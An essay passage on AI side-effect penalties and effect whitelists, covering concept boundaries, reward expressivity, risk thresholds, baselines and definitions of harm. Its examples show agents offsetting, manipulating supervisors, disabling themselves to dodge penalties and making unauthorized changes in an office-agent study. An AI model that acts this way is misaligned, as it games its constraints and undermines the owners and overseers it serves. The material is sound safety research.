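How much the designer has to know also depends on how simple the boundary is between permitted and refused changes. A cautious whitelist relies on Arbital's point that "any impact" may be simpler to describe than "important impact." The refused changes can form one large, simple category, as long as it includes everything people would mind. An empty list has the simplest boundary, but then the robot does nothing. Each useful entry takes some changes out of the refused category, and the designer has to know that people would mind none of them.

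How much the list permits depends on how the AI generalizes from examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives a case in which someone approves the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers," which also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too and admits nine numbers, "prime numbers from 3 to 19" admits seven, and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits four. A conservative AI would look for a rule that admits few cases but is still reasonably simple.

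The same entry applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito. The designer shows it five burritos and five other things. If none of the examples was poisonous, the simplest rule may admit poisoned burritos. The designer could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, but the AI might still not learn to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. The designer hopes that a rule drawn narrowly around the five good burritos would exclude all three poisons, even though nobody listed them. The rule still has to be wide enough to admit a sixth burrito that differs from the first five.

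Readers took the method to be an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty on wrong approvals, and one suggested weighting them a hundred times as heavily as wrong refusals. Yudkowsky thought this description left out the reason for the method, which is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designer doesn't know about. The AI therefore cannot work out what the designer meant and has to stay very close to the examples it has seen. Yudkowsky also warned that even a simple, narrow category might contain a few dangerous cases that a powerful enough optimizer could find. This matters less for a dishwashing robot than for an AI that can invent new ways to make burritos.

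Armstrong also argued that low impact is easier to define than a good objective because people disagree much less about what a low-impact agent should do than about morality. People of all political, moral and cultural views would tell it to avoid smashing vases needlessly and to ignore air currents. One definition of low impact could therefore serve people who would write very different full objectives.

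Armstrong offered no survey to support this, and vases and air currents are easy cases. In the office tasks described earlier, the annotators reached no clear majority on about a quarter of the changes. Agreement also doesn't show that a category is simple, since nearly everyone would object to the mood-altering cure in Yudkowsky's example of a complicated category. When people widely agree, the designer doesn't have to argue about whose morality to use, but still has to get the shared knowledge into the machine.

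### Counting the judgments

The ten dishes allow a rough count of how much information a designer has to supply. Approving or refusing each of the 30 changes takes 30 bits. A full objective has to compare whole states of the kitchen, and ten dishes with six possible conditions each have 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 joint states. Specifying a strict ranking of *n* things takes log₂(*n*!) bits, or about 1.5 billion here. By this count, the list is about 50 million times shorter.

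The comparison is unfair, though, because the designer judged the dishes one at a time for the list but all together for the ranking. Suppose the designer also scores the dishes one at a time and adds up the scores. Each of the six conditions then needs a number, and since only differences matter, one can be zero. The other five are enough to score all 60 million states. At ten bits each, they take 50 bits, not much more than the list.

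A list of permissions can also be far longer than a ranking. If the designer gave a separate answer for every change from one state of the whole kitchen to another, the list would need about 60 million times 60 million answers. A ranking is shorter because it is transitive, so once the designer has put state A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Permissions need not follow any such pattern.

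| What the designer writes | Dishes judged one at a time | Dishes judged all together |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for changes | 30 bits | About 3.7 quadrillion bits |
| Scores or a ranking of states | Five numbers, or about 50 bits | About 1.5 billion bits |

Almost all of the saving comes from judging the dishes separately, and very little from permitting changes instead of scoring them. Judging the dishes separately is safe only if a change that is acceptable for one dish stays acceptable whatever happens to the others. The count is also correct only if the same rules apply to all ten dishes. If each dish had its own rules, the list would take 300 bits and the scores 50 numbers.

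However, bits measure the number of answers, not how hard they are to give. Most owners can easily say that a robot may not chip a dish, but would struggle to say how many clean dishes would make up for one chip. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, but a designer who writes a list can forbid both without doing so.

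### Converting between permissions and scores

Many scorings lead to the same list. Suppose a clean dish scores 1, a dirty one 0 and a broken one −1, and the designer permits every change that raises the score. The list then permits only cleaning and repairs. If a broken dish scores −1,000 instead, the list stays the same.

The two scorings still disagree about risk. If a way of washing a dirty dish works 99 percent of the time and breaks the dish 1 percent of the time, its expected value under the first scoring is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the robot should use it. Under the second, it is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the robot should leave the dish dirty. Although anyone with a full objective can work out a list from it, the list doesn't contain enough information to recover the objective.

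Conversion in the other direction can also fail. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, and a Markov reward depends only on the present step (the state, the action and the state that follows). Abel and colleagues proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies the best ones.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it takes a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might visit two rooms and have to put a warning sign in exactly one of them. If a reward makes "first room only" a best policy, then placing a sign must be a best choice in the first room, and not placing one must be a best choice in the second. If the same reward also makes "second room only" a best policy, the opposite choices must be best too. Either choice is then best in either room, so the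 robot earns just as much reward by putting signs in both rooms or in neither.

Part of the difficulty comes from requiring all the acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose the owner objects only to leaving both rooms without a sign. No reward can make the other three policies equally good and also better than the bad one. But if the three only have to be better than the bad one, the designer can reward a sign more than no sign in each room.

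Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of policies in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets fitted no reward. The share that fitted one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

An effect whitelist is simpler than an arbitrary set of policies. If the agent's description of the world records the condition of each object, the designer can turn the list into a Markov reward by giving 0 for every permitted change and −1 for every unlisted one. Policies that never cause an unlisted change then total 0, and all others total less. A whitelist whose entries each describe one room could not express "a sign in exactly one room" either. So the theorem proves that not all permissions can be written as rewards, but it does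 not rule out writing ordinary effect whitelists that way.

The failures also depend on what the designer includes in the state and in the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes work showing that constructing a new state in a simple way can resolve one of the counterexamples. In the signs example, the state could record whether the robot has already put one down. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several components can characterize every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

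Rewards can also express things that permissions cannot. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards with linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "the robot eventually reaches the sink." When nothing is random, a formula only divides policies into those that meet the condition and those that do not, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst. A reward can do this by assigning them 1, 0 and −1. A whitelist used as a flat prohibition has the same limit as the formula.

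### Eighty decibels

The most ambitious version of the argument for caution concerns catastrophes. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad described a plan for people and AI systems to build a detailed model of the world and then prove, within that model, that an AI's behavior stays within agreed limits. The plan relies on what davidad called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that there is a set of features of the course of events, each understandable to people and scored at zero or below, such that humanity would very likely survive if every score stayed near zero. It also holds that available technology could probably keep the scores there. Davidad, who later became a program director at the British research agency ARIA, has since marked the essay as largely outdated and replaced it with a later program.

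*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) gives davidad's example of a person who has no deep understanding of music but can still be confident that their hearing is safe if they keep the sound below 80 decibels. This rule requires one number and some knowledge of ears. As cautious rules usually do, it also excludes a good deal that is harmless, such as a short loud passage in a symphony.

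Davidad expected many of the limits to protect boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. Such limits might prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Davidad intended this omission, aiming to prevent the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones without stating everything people value. Davidad compared this approach with laws, which have reduced harm by defining more and more formally what is definitely bad.

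The hypothesis is mainly about which outcomes to forbid, and it does not obviously apply to a list of permitted effects. With a single variable, the two kinds of list are equivalent, since forbidding sound above 80 decibels permits all sound below it. With many variables, a list of forbidden outcomes (a blacklist) differs from a list of permitted effects (a whitelist), because only the whitelist rules out changes that nobody considered.

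A whitelist entry such as "silence becomes music" puts no limit on the volume, so the designer would have to add an 80-decibel limit to it. The features in davidad's hypothesis describe a whole course of events, while a whitelist checks changes one by one, so two loudspeakers at 78 decibels could each pass even though together they produce about 81. If the hypothesis is true, it gives designers some short conditions to attach to entries, but it doesn't follow that a short list of entries is safe.

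Kolly and Segerie doubted that such limits would be enough for long. Davidad was hopeful about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks until somebody found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie thought that relying on a partial solution for decades could be dangerous, because the AI would have a great deal of influence in the meantime. One reader of their essay asked for concrete examples, and wanted to know whether the plan would let AI systems run household robots at all.

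A critic of the emphasis on boundaries imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops. People die, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. A defender answered that the AI would have broken an agreement, which could count as a kind of theft. A whitelist has the same gap, because if doing nothing counts as causing nothing, an agent that stops work makes no unlisted change, even though the people who relied on it may be ruined.

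### An AI that avoids harm too well

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro questions whether an AI strongly committed to avoiding harm would be safe. Deontology is a family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them.

This leads to strange conclusions if applied strictly. Nearly every life contains pain, so creating a person causes some harm, and the good parts of a typical life may not outweigh the bad by enough to justify that harm. An AI that reasoned this way might expect people to use it to help create enormous numbers of people. If it wanted to minimize its own wrongdoing over time, it could decide to disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now rather than risk helping to create 10²³ or more. A related argument implies that the AI should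 do as little as possible, because almost any action slightly changes who will be born.

A whitelist would forbid the attack on humanity, since no sensible list includes it. It also requires less of the AI than the moral theories D'Alessandro discusses, because the AI does not have to work out for itself what counts as harm.

But an agent that treats the list as a penalty to minimize could still reason in a similar way. Suppose the owner plans to give a robot 20 jobs, each with an expected penalty of 0.5*w*, where *w* is the penalty for one unlisted change. If the robot wrecks its motor on the first day, it incurs a penalty of *w* once and avoids 10*w*. When *w* is large compared with the rewards for the jobs, wrecking the motor is the better plan. D'Alessandro describes a similar disagreement among deontologists. Some think an agent should commit a small violation now to prevent itself from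 committing more later, while others think it may prevent them only by permissible means. A flat prohibition on every unlisted change would rule out wrecking the motor.

### The chance of an unlisted effect

A flat prohibition on unlisted effects causes problems when the agent is uncertain what its actions will do. A robot carrying a dish may slip, so even an ordinary job has some chance of an unlisted effect.

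Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and may be doing so on purpose. The only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier. Nobody can apply a rule against intentionally killing an innocent person to this case without first deciding how sure of the skier's guilt one has to be.

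In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considered three ways to apply such a rule. It could forbid every act that has any chance of breaking it, which would rule out nearly everything, or only acts that are certain to break it, in which case it would almost never apply. The third option is to forbid acts whose chance of breaking it exceeds some threshold. Criminal courts face the same choice, since a court that required absolute certainty would never convict anyone, while one that accepts less will sometimes punish the innocent. The designer of a whitelist therefore has to choose a probability and forbid any act whose chance of an unlisted effect is higher.

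Huemer pointed out that two acts can each fall below a risk threshold but exceed it together. If the threshold is 5 percent, a robot may perform either of two independent acts that each carry a 4 percent risk of an unlisted effect. If it performs both, the chance of at least one unlisted effect is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 percent. Over many acts, the combined risk can far exceed the threshold. If a robot has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a vase each time it crosses a room, the chance that it breaks the vase within 100 crossings is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

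Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, replied to Jackson and Smith that moral constraints protect individual people, so an agent need not add up the risks it imposes on different people. That may be right about human rights, but it doesn't apply to the vase, because the same owner bears the risk of all 100 crossings.

The designer could instead set a limit on the total risk. To keep the chance of an unlisted effect over 100 crossings at 1 percent, each crossing can have a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000. For 10,000 crossings, the limit is about 1 in a million per crossing.

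A limit on the risk of each act also depends on what counts as one act. A crossing with a risk of about 1 percent exceeds a limit of 0.5 percent, but if the robot treats it as ten steps with a risk of 0.1 percent each, every step is within the limit. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) discusses this dependence as one of the problems with ignoring small enough chances of violating a duty.

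D'Alessandro adds that a threshold gives no guidance when every available act exceeds it. A falling robot may have to land on either a vase or a child, and a list that forbids both equally gives it no reason to land on the vase.

A single threshold, like the single penalty weight in Turner's design, treats all unlisted effects alike, but an owner may accept a 1 percent risk of a chipped dish and not a 1 percent risk of a broken leg. The designer could set a separate threshold for each kind of effect. But making the threshold for broken legs 10,000 times lower than the one for chipped dishes is close to scoring a broken leg as 10,000 times worse, and the list was supposed to make such scores unnecessary. The designer could instead be cautious and apply the strictest threshold to every effect. If that threshold is 1 in a million, a robot that drops one dish in every 5,000 would never be allowed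 to pick one up.

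## Deciding what counts as one effect and who caused it

Before estimating how likely a robot is to cause an unlisted effect, someone has to decide which changes count as the same effect and which count as caused by the robot. These decisions affect what the list permits, even though they don't appear on it.

### When a floor becomes loose tiles

Suppose a whitelist has no entry for "floor becomes loose tiles," so a robot is penalized for breaking up a floor. Turner pointed out that the robot might later classify the floor as a collection of adjacent tiles. A tile it pries up is still a tile, so no object has changed class and the robot gets no penalty, even though nobody has edited the list.

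AI safety researchers call this an ontological crisis, in which an agent changes how it divides the world into classes and it becomes unclear how to apply rules written for the old classes. Turner first considered requiring a rule to give the same world the same score under both descriptions, which would keep the penalty for prying up a tile. But somebody would have to translate the old classes into the new ones, and even with the right translation, Turner thought it would be hard to prove that a whitelist kept its meaning.

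A full objective that mentions floors has the same weakness. The example has little bearing on the information claim, because the owner wanted an intact floor all along. The designer doesn't know how to translate between two descriptions of the same room, which is a different problem from not knowing what the owner values. The example does matter for the error claim, because a list that was safe when the designer wrote it can become unsafe as the robot learns.

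### Waste, hard drives and frozen brains

Classes can also be too coarse from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. The reaction that produces the least waste may release mostly toxic substances, while another releases more waste but only harmless gases such as oxygen. Adjusting the penalty weight doesn't help, because a heavy penalty shuts the plant down and a light one lets it release the toxins.

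A whitelist entry that permits "waste released" would have the same fault, but the designer could replace it with "oxygen released" and refuse everything else. This takes a small value judgment, because the designer needs to know that people don't mind oxygen but doesn't have to rank the toxins.

The hard drive wiped by a magnet is a harder case. If the designer adds the classes "drive with data" and "blank drive," the agent will be penalized for using the magnet, but not for overwriting the owner's photographs with random numbers, since the drive still holds data. A separate class for every pattern of bits would catch this too, but it would also make saving a file an unlisted change. The designer needs something in between that groups the patterns by what the owner can do with them, because changing one bit may make no visible difference to a photograph but can turn an encryption key into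 one that no longer unlocks the owner's files.

The strongest argument that grouping depends on values is Arbital's example of the frozen brain. Programmers teach an AI the category "person" from examples. They label Alice, Bob and Carol as people, label rocks and shoes as not people, and want the AI to ask about chimpanzees and dolphins. They forget to include a brain that somebody has frozen in the hope of reviving it. By many natural measures this brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the simplest category that fits the examples will probably exclude it.

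The same thing can happen in Turner's second version, which uses a map of objects. Suppose the whitelist permits "rock becomes gravel," which runs from (0, 0) to (0, 5). Crushing the frozen brain runs from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so the start points and the end points are each 2 apart and the penalty is 4. A comparable injury to Alice, from (9, 0) to (9, 5), would have a penalty of 18. The robot treats the brain almost as a rock because the map places it close to one. Telling the robot to ask about doubtful cases may not help, because it may be very confident that the brain is not a person.

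A narrower entry that covers only ordinary rocks would protect the brain, as long as the map records some difference between the two. The designer would not have to decide whether a frozen brain is a person. So even here a cautious list does not need a complete account of personhood, but it does need a map that distinguishes things people may have reason to treat differently.

### Repainting tiles and switching traffic lights

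A supervisor cannot demonstrate every acceptable change, so the agent has to generalize. One reader of Turner's proposal asked how it would express "you can paint any tile." With six colors there are 30 possible repaintings, and the recordings will probably not show all of them, so the agent should infer the rest from a few. But an AI that controls traffic lights should not infer from "red light becomes green light" that it may also switch a light straight from green to red.

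Turner accepted the difficulty. With the map, listing one repainting might reduce the penalty for others without removing it, but Turner did not see how to get sensible generalization in both cases.

Suppose that, under the distance formula, changing a tile from red to blue and changing a light from red to green each cover a distance of 4. The reverse of each change starts 4 away from the listed start and ends 4 away from the listed end, so it scores 8. The agent may reverse both changes if the designer tolerates scores up to 8, and neither otherwise. The cases differ because drivers rely on an amber light to warn them, which the distances do not include.

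The same reader suggested adding every change that a chain of listed changes could produce. This would go wrong for the traffic light. "Green becomes amber" and "amber becomes red" are both permitted, so chaining them would also permit the light to switch directly from green to red.

How far a permission should extend depends on what people use a thing for. Tiles are often decorative, but the yellow ones at the edge of a railway platform warn passengers to stand back. Knowing these uses means knowing about people, but much of that is ordinary factual knowledge about roads and railways. An agent can learn that drivers expect an amber light without knowing how to weigh their safety against everything else they value.

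### Whether effects exist apart from a description

Turner's later doubts about "effects" were partly about how an agent represents the world. On this view, a good impact measure should give roughly the same answer under any representation, since the action and its results don't change. A whitelist fails this test, as the floor example shows. Turner thought it very unlikely that any reliable method could pick out effects across all representations and environments without drawing on human values.

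A participant in the 2019 discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* drew a similar lesson from a measure that compares which states an agent can still reach. Studying it showed them how value-laden the agent's way of dividing up the world must be for the comparison to mean anything.

However, a robot in one kitchen only needs a representation that divides that kitchen roughly as the owner does, not a method that works for every representation and environment. It may be able to learn this representation. The reader who brought up the traffic light thought learned maps could spare designers from writing out far too many transitions by hand. Such learning may carry over between tasks because, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, side effects may resemble each other more than the tasks do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking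 over furniture.

Some of the information may already be present in the agent's environment. Lindner and colleagues describe a method that infers which features people care about by assuming that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An intact vase on a table is some evidence that somebody wants it intact. Lindner and colleagues also describe a method in which the agent asks a supervisor which features it may change, choosing the most informative questions it can.

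A learned division can still be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Krakovna observed that an agent that cannot perceive air molecules will rightly ignore them, but may also miss poisonous gas. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI might benefit from changing its representation to predict better, and its designers would then have no control over how finely it divides the world. A learned representation may therefore reduce the designer's work at first, but the groups may later change.

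### Comparing with what would have happened

Even with suitable groups, the designer has to decide which changes count as the agent's. Daniel Filan gave an example in *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of tests for agents with impact penalties. A robot folds laundry while its owner eats sushi in the next room. If "sushi becomes eaten sushi" is not on the whitelist, a clingy robot, which is penalized for its owner's changes as well as its own, has a reason to take the plate away.

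Clinginess also makes a whitelist much longer. The designer could add an entry for eating sushi, but would also need entries for everything else the people in the house might reasonably do. The list would have to describe acceptable behavior for humans as well as for the robot. Turner feared that a sufficiently capable agent might find it easiest to prevent unlisted changes by putting objects into some kind of protected stasis.

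A baseline avoids this by excluding changes that would have happened anyway. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested three baselines in small simulated worlds, including the sushi test that Krakovna described on AXRP. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took the sushi off the belt under two of the three penalties tested. When the baseline was the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing from the beginning, the agents left the sushi alone.

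But this second baseline caused a problem in another world, where the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because a broken vase matched the baseline. Turner calls this offsetting. The third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt, the method has to simulate what follows from acting and from not acting.

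But doing nothing is not always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if the AI driving it stops acting. Measured against inaction, the AI would get no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but such defaults are hard to define for every task. Undoing one's own effects is also sometimes desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If wind through the open door will knock over a vase, the robot should close the door behind it, but the third baseline penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door.

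Turner had suggested a simpler adjustment for whitelists, a quota. It penalizes the agent for an unlisted kind of change only if that kind of change happens more often than it would have without the agent. If a family would have broken two plates this week, the robot gets no penalty for the first two broken plates. It could therefore prevent the family's accidents and break two plates itself to save time.

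None of these baselines requires a complete account of human values, but choosing between them requires a view about what people should expect of the agent. Doing nothing may be an acceptable default for a laundry robot, but to choose a default for a self-driving car, the designer has to know something about how people drive.

### How remote a cause can be

Turner illustrated the problem of responsibility with a small forest fire in California. You might light the fire yourself, or do something that starts it at some distance. You might deliberately persuade somebody to light it, or predictably provoke them without meaning to. Or some tiny act of yours might eventually lead to a fire, perhaps through a person who was never inclined to start one. Turner was not sure that these cases differ in responsibility if taken literally, because in each one the fire happens if you act and not otherwise.

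People usually hold each other responsible for what they could foresee. In Krakovna's example, somebody who walks into a busy street and gets hit by a car is responsible for it, while somebody hit by a brick falling from a building is not. This rule works less well for an agent that can predict far more than people can. If the agent is not penalized for effects that people would consider unforeseeable, it has a reason to pursue its goals through them.

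In one of Filan's examples, an AI has to cool a data center. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, almost anything the AI does will change where hurricanes form. It could cool the building normally, or it could steer hurricanes toward industrial countries so that those countries emit less greenhouse gas. The total number of hurricanes stays about the same either way. Listing "calm weather becomes hurricane" as a permitted effect allows the attack, but leaving it out may prevent the AI from cooling anything.

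Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events as a possible solution. Normal cooling would leave each city's chance of a hurricane almost unchanged, while steering would raise it sharply for some cities. They knew of no impact penalty that used this idea.

### Getting somebody else to break the vase

Turner tried to cure clinginess by identifying the agent's own effects. In the simplest case, where the agent makes a single choice, the rule is:

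penalized effects = effects when the agent acts, leaving out effects that would occur if it did nothing

Turner then extended the rule to agents that act repeatedly among people who react to them. If the agent moves a vase and a person chooses to break it, the rule should not penalize the agent for the person's choice. But then the agent can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage for it.

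Turner concluded that penalties based on the state of the world force a trade-off. Penalizing an agent more for what people do gives it more reason to control them, but penalizing it less lets it gain more by manipulating them. A designer could make an exception for manipulation, but would have to define it. Turner saw no way, without a value judgment about acceptable influence, to distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which they decide to break it.

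A whitelist could block this by leaving out "person who wants the vase intact becomes person who wants it broken," but that could also block telling an owner that the vase contains lead paint, since the news might cause the same change. People often want this kind of honest information from an assistant. If the designer permits changes of mind that come from accurate information, the agent can still choose which accurate facts to mention. Such entries are clearly value-laden, and they would be among the hardest on any list to write.

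Filan's test cases give mixed evidence on Turner's claim. In one, an agent can make a sandwich, release nanobots that eat the world, or talk people into building the nanobots. Filan found that most published methods would make the sandwich and, in a second case, leave the owner's sushi alone, so they escape the trade-off in both. In a third case, a system learns in the evening that its supervisor will probably ask for an ice age the next day. It can wait, or it can manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch. Filan believed that every published method, in its default form, would manipulate the supervisor. A reader objected that penalties with the third baseline should pass, and Filan withdrew his first reply.

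The trade-off is a serious difficulty for known methods, but nobody has proved that it is unavoidable. Turner had spent little time on the problem and thought a better formulation might exist. Experiments have not settled the matter either. The person in the sushi world only waits at the end of the belt, and no agent can talk to them.

### What definitions of harm need as inputs

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define precisely when someone causes harm. Their definitions show which parts of the judgment come from a causal model and which a person has to supply.

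Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The survival rates are the same, but nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it. Half of those who die from treatment 2 would have lived without treatment, so it harms 10 percent of patients.

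Their definition compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been had the agent taken a default action, and counts only the losses. A whitelist faces the same choice of comparison. If "sick patient becomes dead patient" is unlisted and each death that counts costs *w*, the expected penalty for treating 100 patients depends on how the designer assigns the deaths:

| Deaths that count as the agent's | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
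|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 20*w* | 20*w* |
| Deaths beyond the 50 expected without treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths of patients who would have lived untreated | 0 | 10*w* |

Only the last rule distinguishes between the treatments. It needs no extra information about what patients value, but it needs a causal model, because survival rates alone do not show who would have lived.

Comparing each case with inaction can also miss harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp which rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so the comparison shows no harm. By the same reasoning, a robot does no harm if it smashes a vase just before a falling shelf would have hit it. The paper uses a definition of causation that holds some actual facts fixed, such as that the rebels never killed anyone. With that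 fact held fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the drone caused their deaths.

Beckers and colleagues say an event harms a person if it causes an outcome worse than some alternative and worse than a default level of well-being. The default matters because failing to give somebody a benefit is not usually harm. A customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causes and the waiter's preferences can be the same in both places, and only the default differs.

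Richens and colleagues use a default action instead, which can give a different verdict. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor caused no harm under their definition, but Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly did.

Both definitions also require a utility function, so neither derives harm from facts alone. A whitelist can do without one, because it only has to identify which changes the agent caused. But judgments about causation depend on how the designer describes the situation, including which alternatives the model contains. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer considers two options, swerving or doing nothing, and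 can argue that swerving prevented something worse. Bob adds a third option, alerting him so that he could steer, and blames the car for not taking it.

These examples support the input claim but not the information claim, because the inputs can be small. Bob's case needs only a ranking of three outcomes, and a visitor can learn the local tipping custom without a theory of human welfare.

### Agents that act through software

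Both decisions are easier in an office system, where programmers have already divided the possible changes into commands and the system records who issued each one. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that use these divisions. One gives each command the least access it needs, and another blocks commands whose results are hard to reverse.

*Task Success Is Not Enough*, the study of email, calendar and ticket tasks, describes each change by the tool, the action, the object, the fields altered and whether outsiders can see it. Across eleven models, agents made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of runs. When the researchers regrouped the changes to permit any further change to an object the agent was already allowed to alter, the rate fell to 13.3 percent. When they counted only changes visible to outsiders, it fell to 7.6 percent.

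In one task, a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models also commented on a linked internal ticket. This comment is a violation under the original grouping but not when only outside effects count. The models' safety ranking changed much less than their violation rates did, and its rank correlations with the original order were 0.96 and 0.83. A company could therefore use such a test to choose a model before settling every question about grouping, but not to decide whether the model's remaining violation rate is acceptable.

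Agents had more trouble with ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails have that title and the user wants only one sent. Agents acted before asking in 38.8 percent of runs on such tasks, while the rate of unauthorized changes on the other tasks was 8.4 percent.

The study counts only changes that the agent makes through its tools, so it has no reason to stop a colleague from deleting a file. But if the agent may send email, it could ask the colleague to delete the file, and the log would show only a permitted email.

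## Whether separately permitted effects stay acceptable in combination

An agent that keeps to its list of permitted effects can still do harm by getting a colleague to delete a file, or by combining changes that are each acceptable alone.

A designer who judges entries one at a time assumes that the acceptability of a change does not depend on what else has changed. Decision theorists call a closely related condition preferential independence. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define it, following Keeney and Raiffa's work of 1976, by dividing the features of the world into a set X and the rest, Y. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for any settings *x*₁ and *x*₂ of X and any settings *y*₁ and *y*₂ of Y:

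*x*₁*y*₁ is at least as good as *x*₂*y*₁ exactly when *x*₁*y*₂ is at least as good as *x*₂*y*₂

For example, if an owner prefers a clean dish to a dirty one while the shelf is dusty, they still prefer a clean dish after the shelf is dusted.

Independence guarantees that a combination of permitted effects is acceptable if each effect is an improvement on its own and preferences are transitive. Suppose a robot may clean dishes and dust shelves, and the owner considers each an improvement. The robot starts with a dirty dish and a dusty shelf, and cleaning the dish makes things better. Dusting the shelf would have been an improvement with the dish dirty, so by independence it is still an improvement with the dish clean. The final state is therefore better than the middle one, which is better than the first, so by transitivity the final state is better than the first. The same argument works for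 any number of changes.

The proof fails if the entries are not all improvements, if the owner's preferences are not transitive, or if the features are not independent. It also doesn't cover trade-offs. Boutilier and colleagues point out that someone may prefer *a*₁ to *a*₂ and *b*₁ to *b*₂, each independently of the other, but these preferences don't determine whether *a*₁ with *b*₂ is better than *a*₂ with *b*₁. So if a list tolerates a scuffed wall for the sake of a clean floor, the proof doesn't guarantee that the combined effects are acceptable.

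### From house to car park

In the original proposal, Turner described the whitelist as "provably closed under transitivity." If the list permits *a* to become *b* and *b* to become *c*, the agent can turn *a* into *c* without penalty by going through *b*. Turner told a reader that people's preferences should work like this too, so anyone who accepts both steps should not object when *a* becomes *c* over time.

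The reader objected that the agent can get from *a* to *c* only if it can take both steps, and that the route through *b* may be much harder than the direct one. Turner agreed that going through *b* could take extra time or resources. For example, if a list permits "red wall becomes white wall" and "white wall becomes blue wall," the robot has to paint a red wall twice to make it blue.

The distance formula also penalizes the shortcut. Suppose the red wall is at (0, 0) on the map, the white one at (0, 3) and the blue one at (4, 3). Painting the wall white and then blue scores 0 at each stage. If the robot paints blue straight over red, the distances between starts and between ends add up to 0 + 4 = 4 for the first entry (red to white) and 3 + 0 = 3 for the second (white to blue). The penalty is the smaller total, 3.

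Extra coats of paint make the list less useful but do no harm. A chain can also be harmful in itself. Suppose an owner approves "old house becomes cleared plot" because they want to renovate by rebuilding, and "cleared plot becomes car park" because they have a vacant plot elsewhere that would be useful for parking. The robot may now demolish the house and pave the ground where it stood. (A vote can produce a similar chain when different majorities approve the two steps.)

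The owner's preferences may still be transitive. Suppose the old house is worth 10 to them, a cleared plot 0, a car park 2 and the renovated house 15. Demolition lowers the value from 10 to 0, and paving then raises it to 2. The owner agreed to demolition only as the first step of a plan they expected to end with the renovated house, but the entry records only their approval of that step.

The designer could list "old house becomes renovated house" as one change, or distinguish a "building site" from a "vacant plot" and permit paving only on the second. Both options require the agent to have information about why the ground is bare, because a building site and a vacant plot may look identical.

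### A dial with 1,001 settings

Some sequences seem to go wrong even though every step is an improvement. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes someone who wears a medical device that applies electric current to the body. In the 1994 version, the dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the wearer may try out different settings, then must either stay at the present setting or advance by one. They receive $10,000 for each advance and can never go back.

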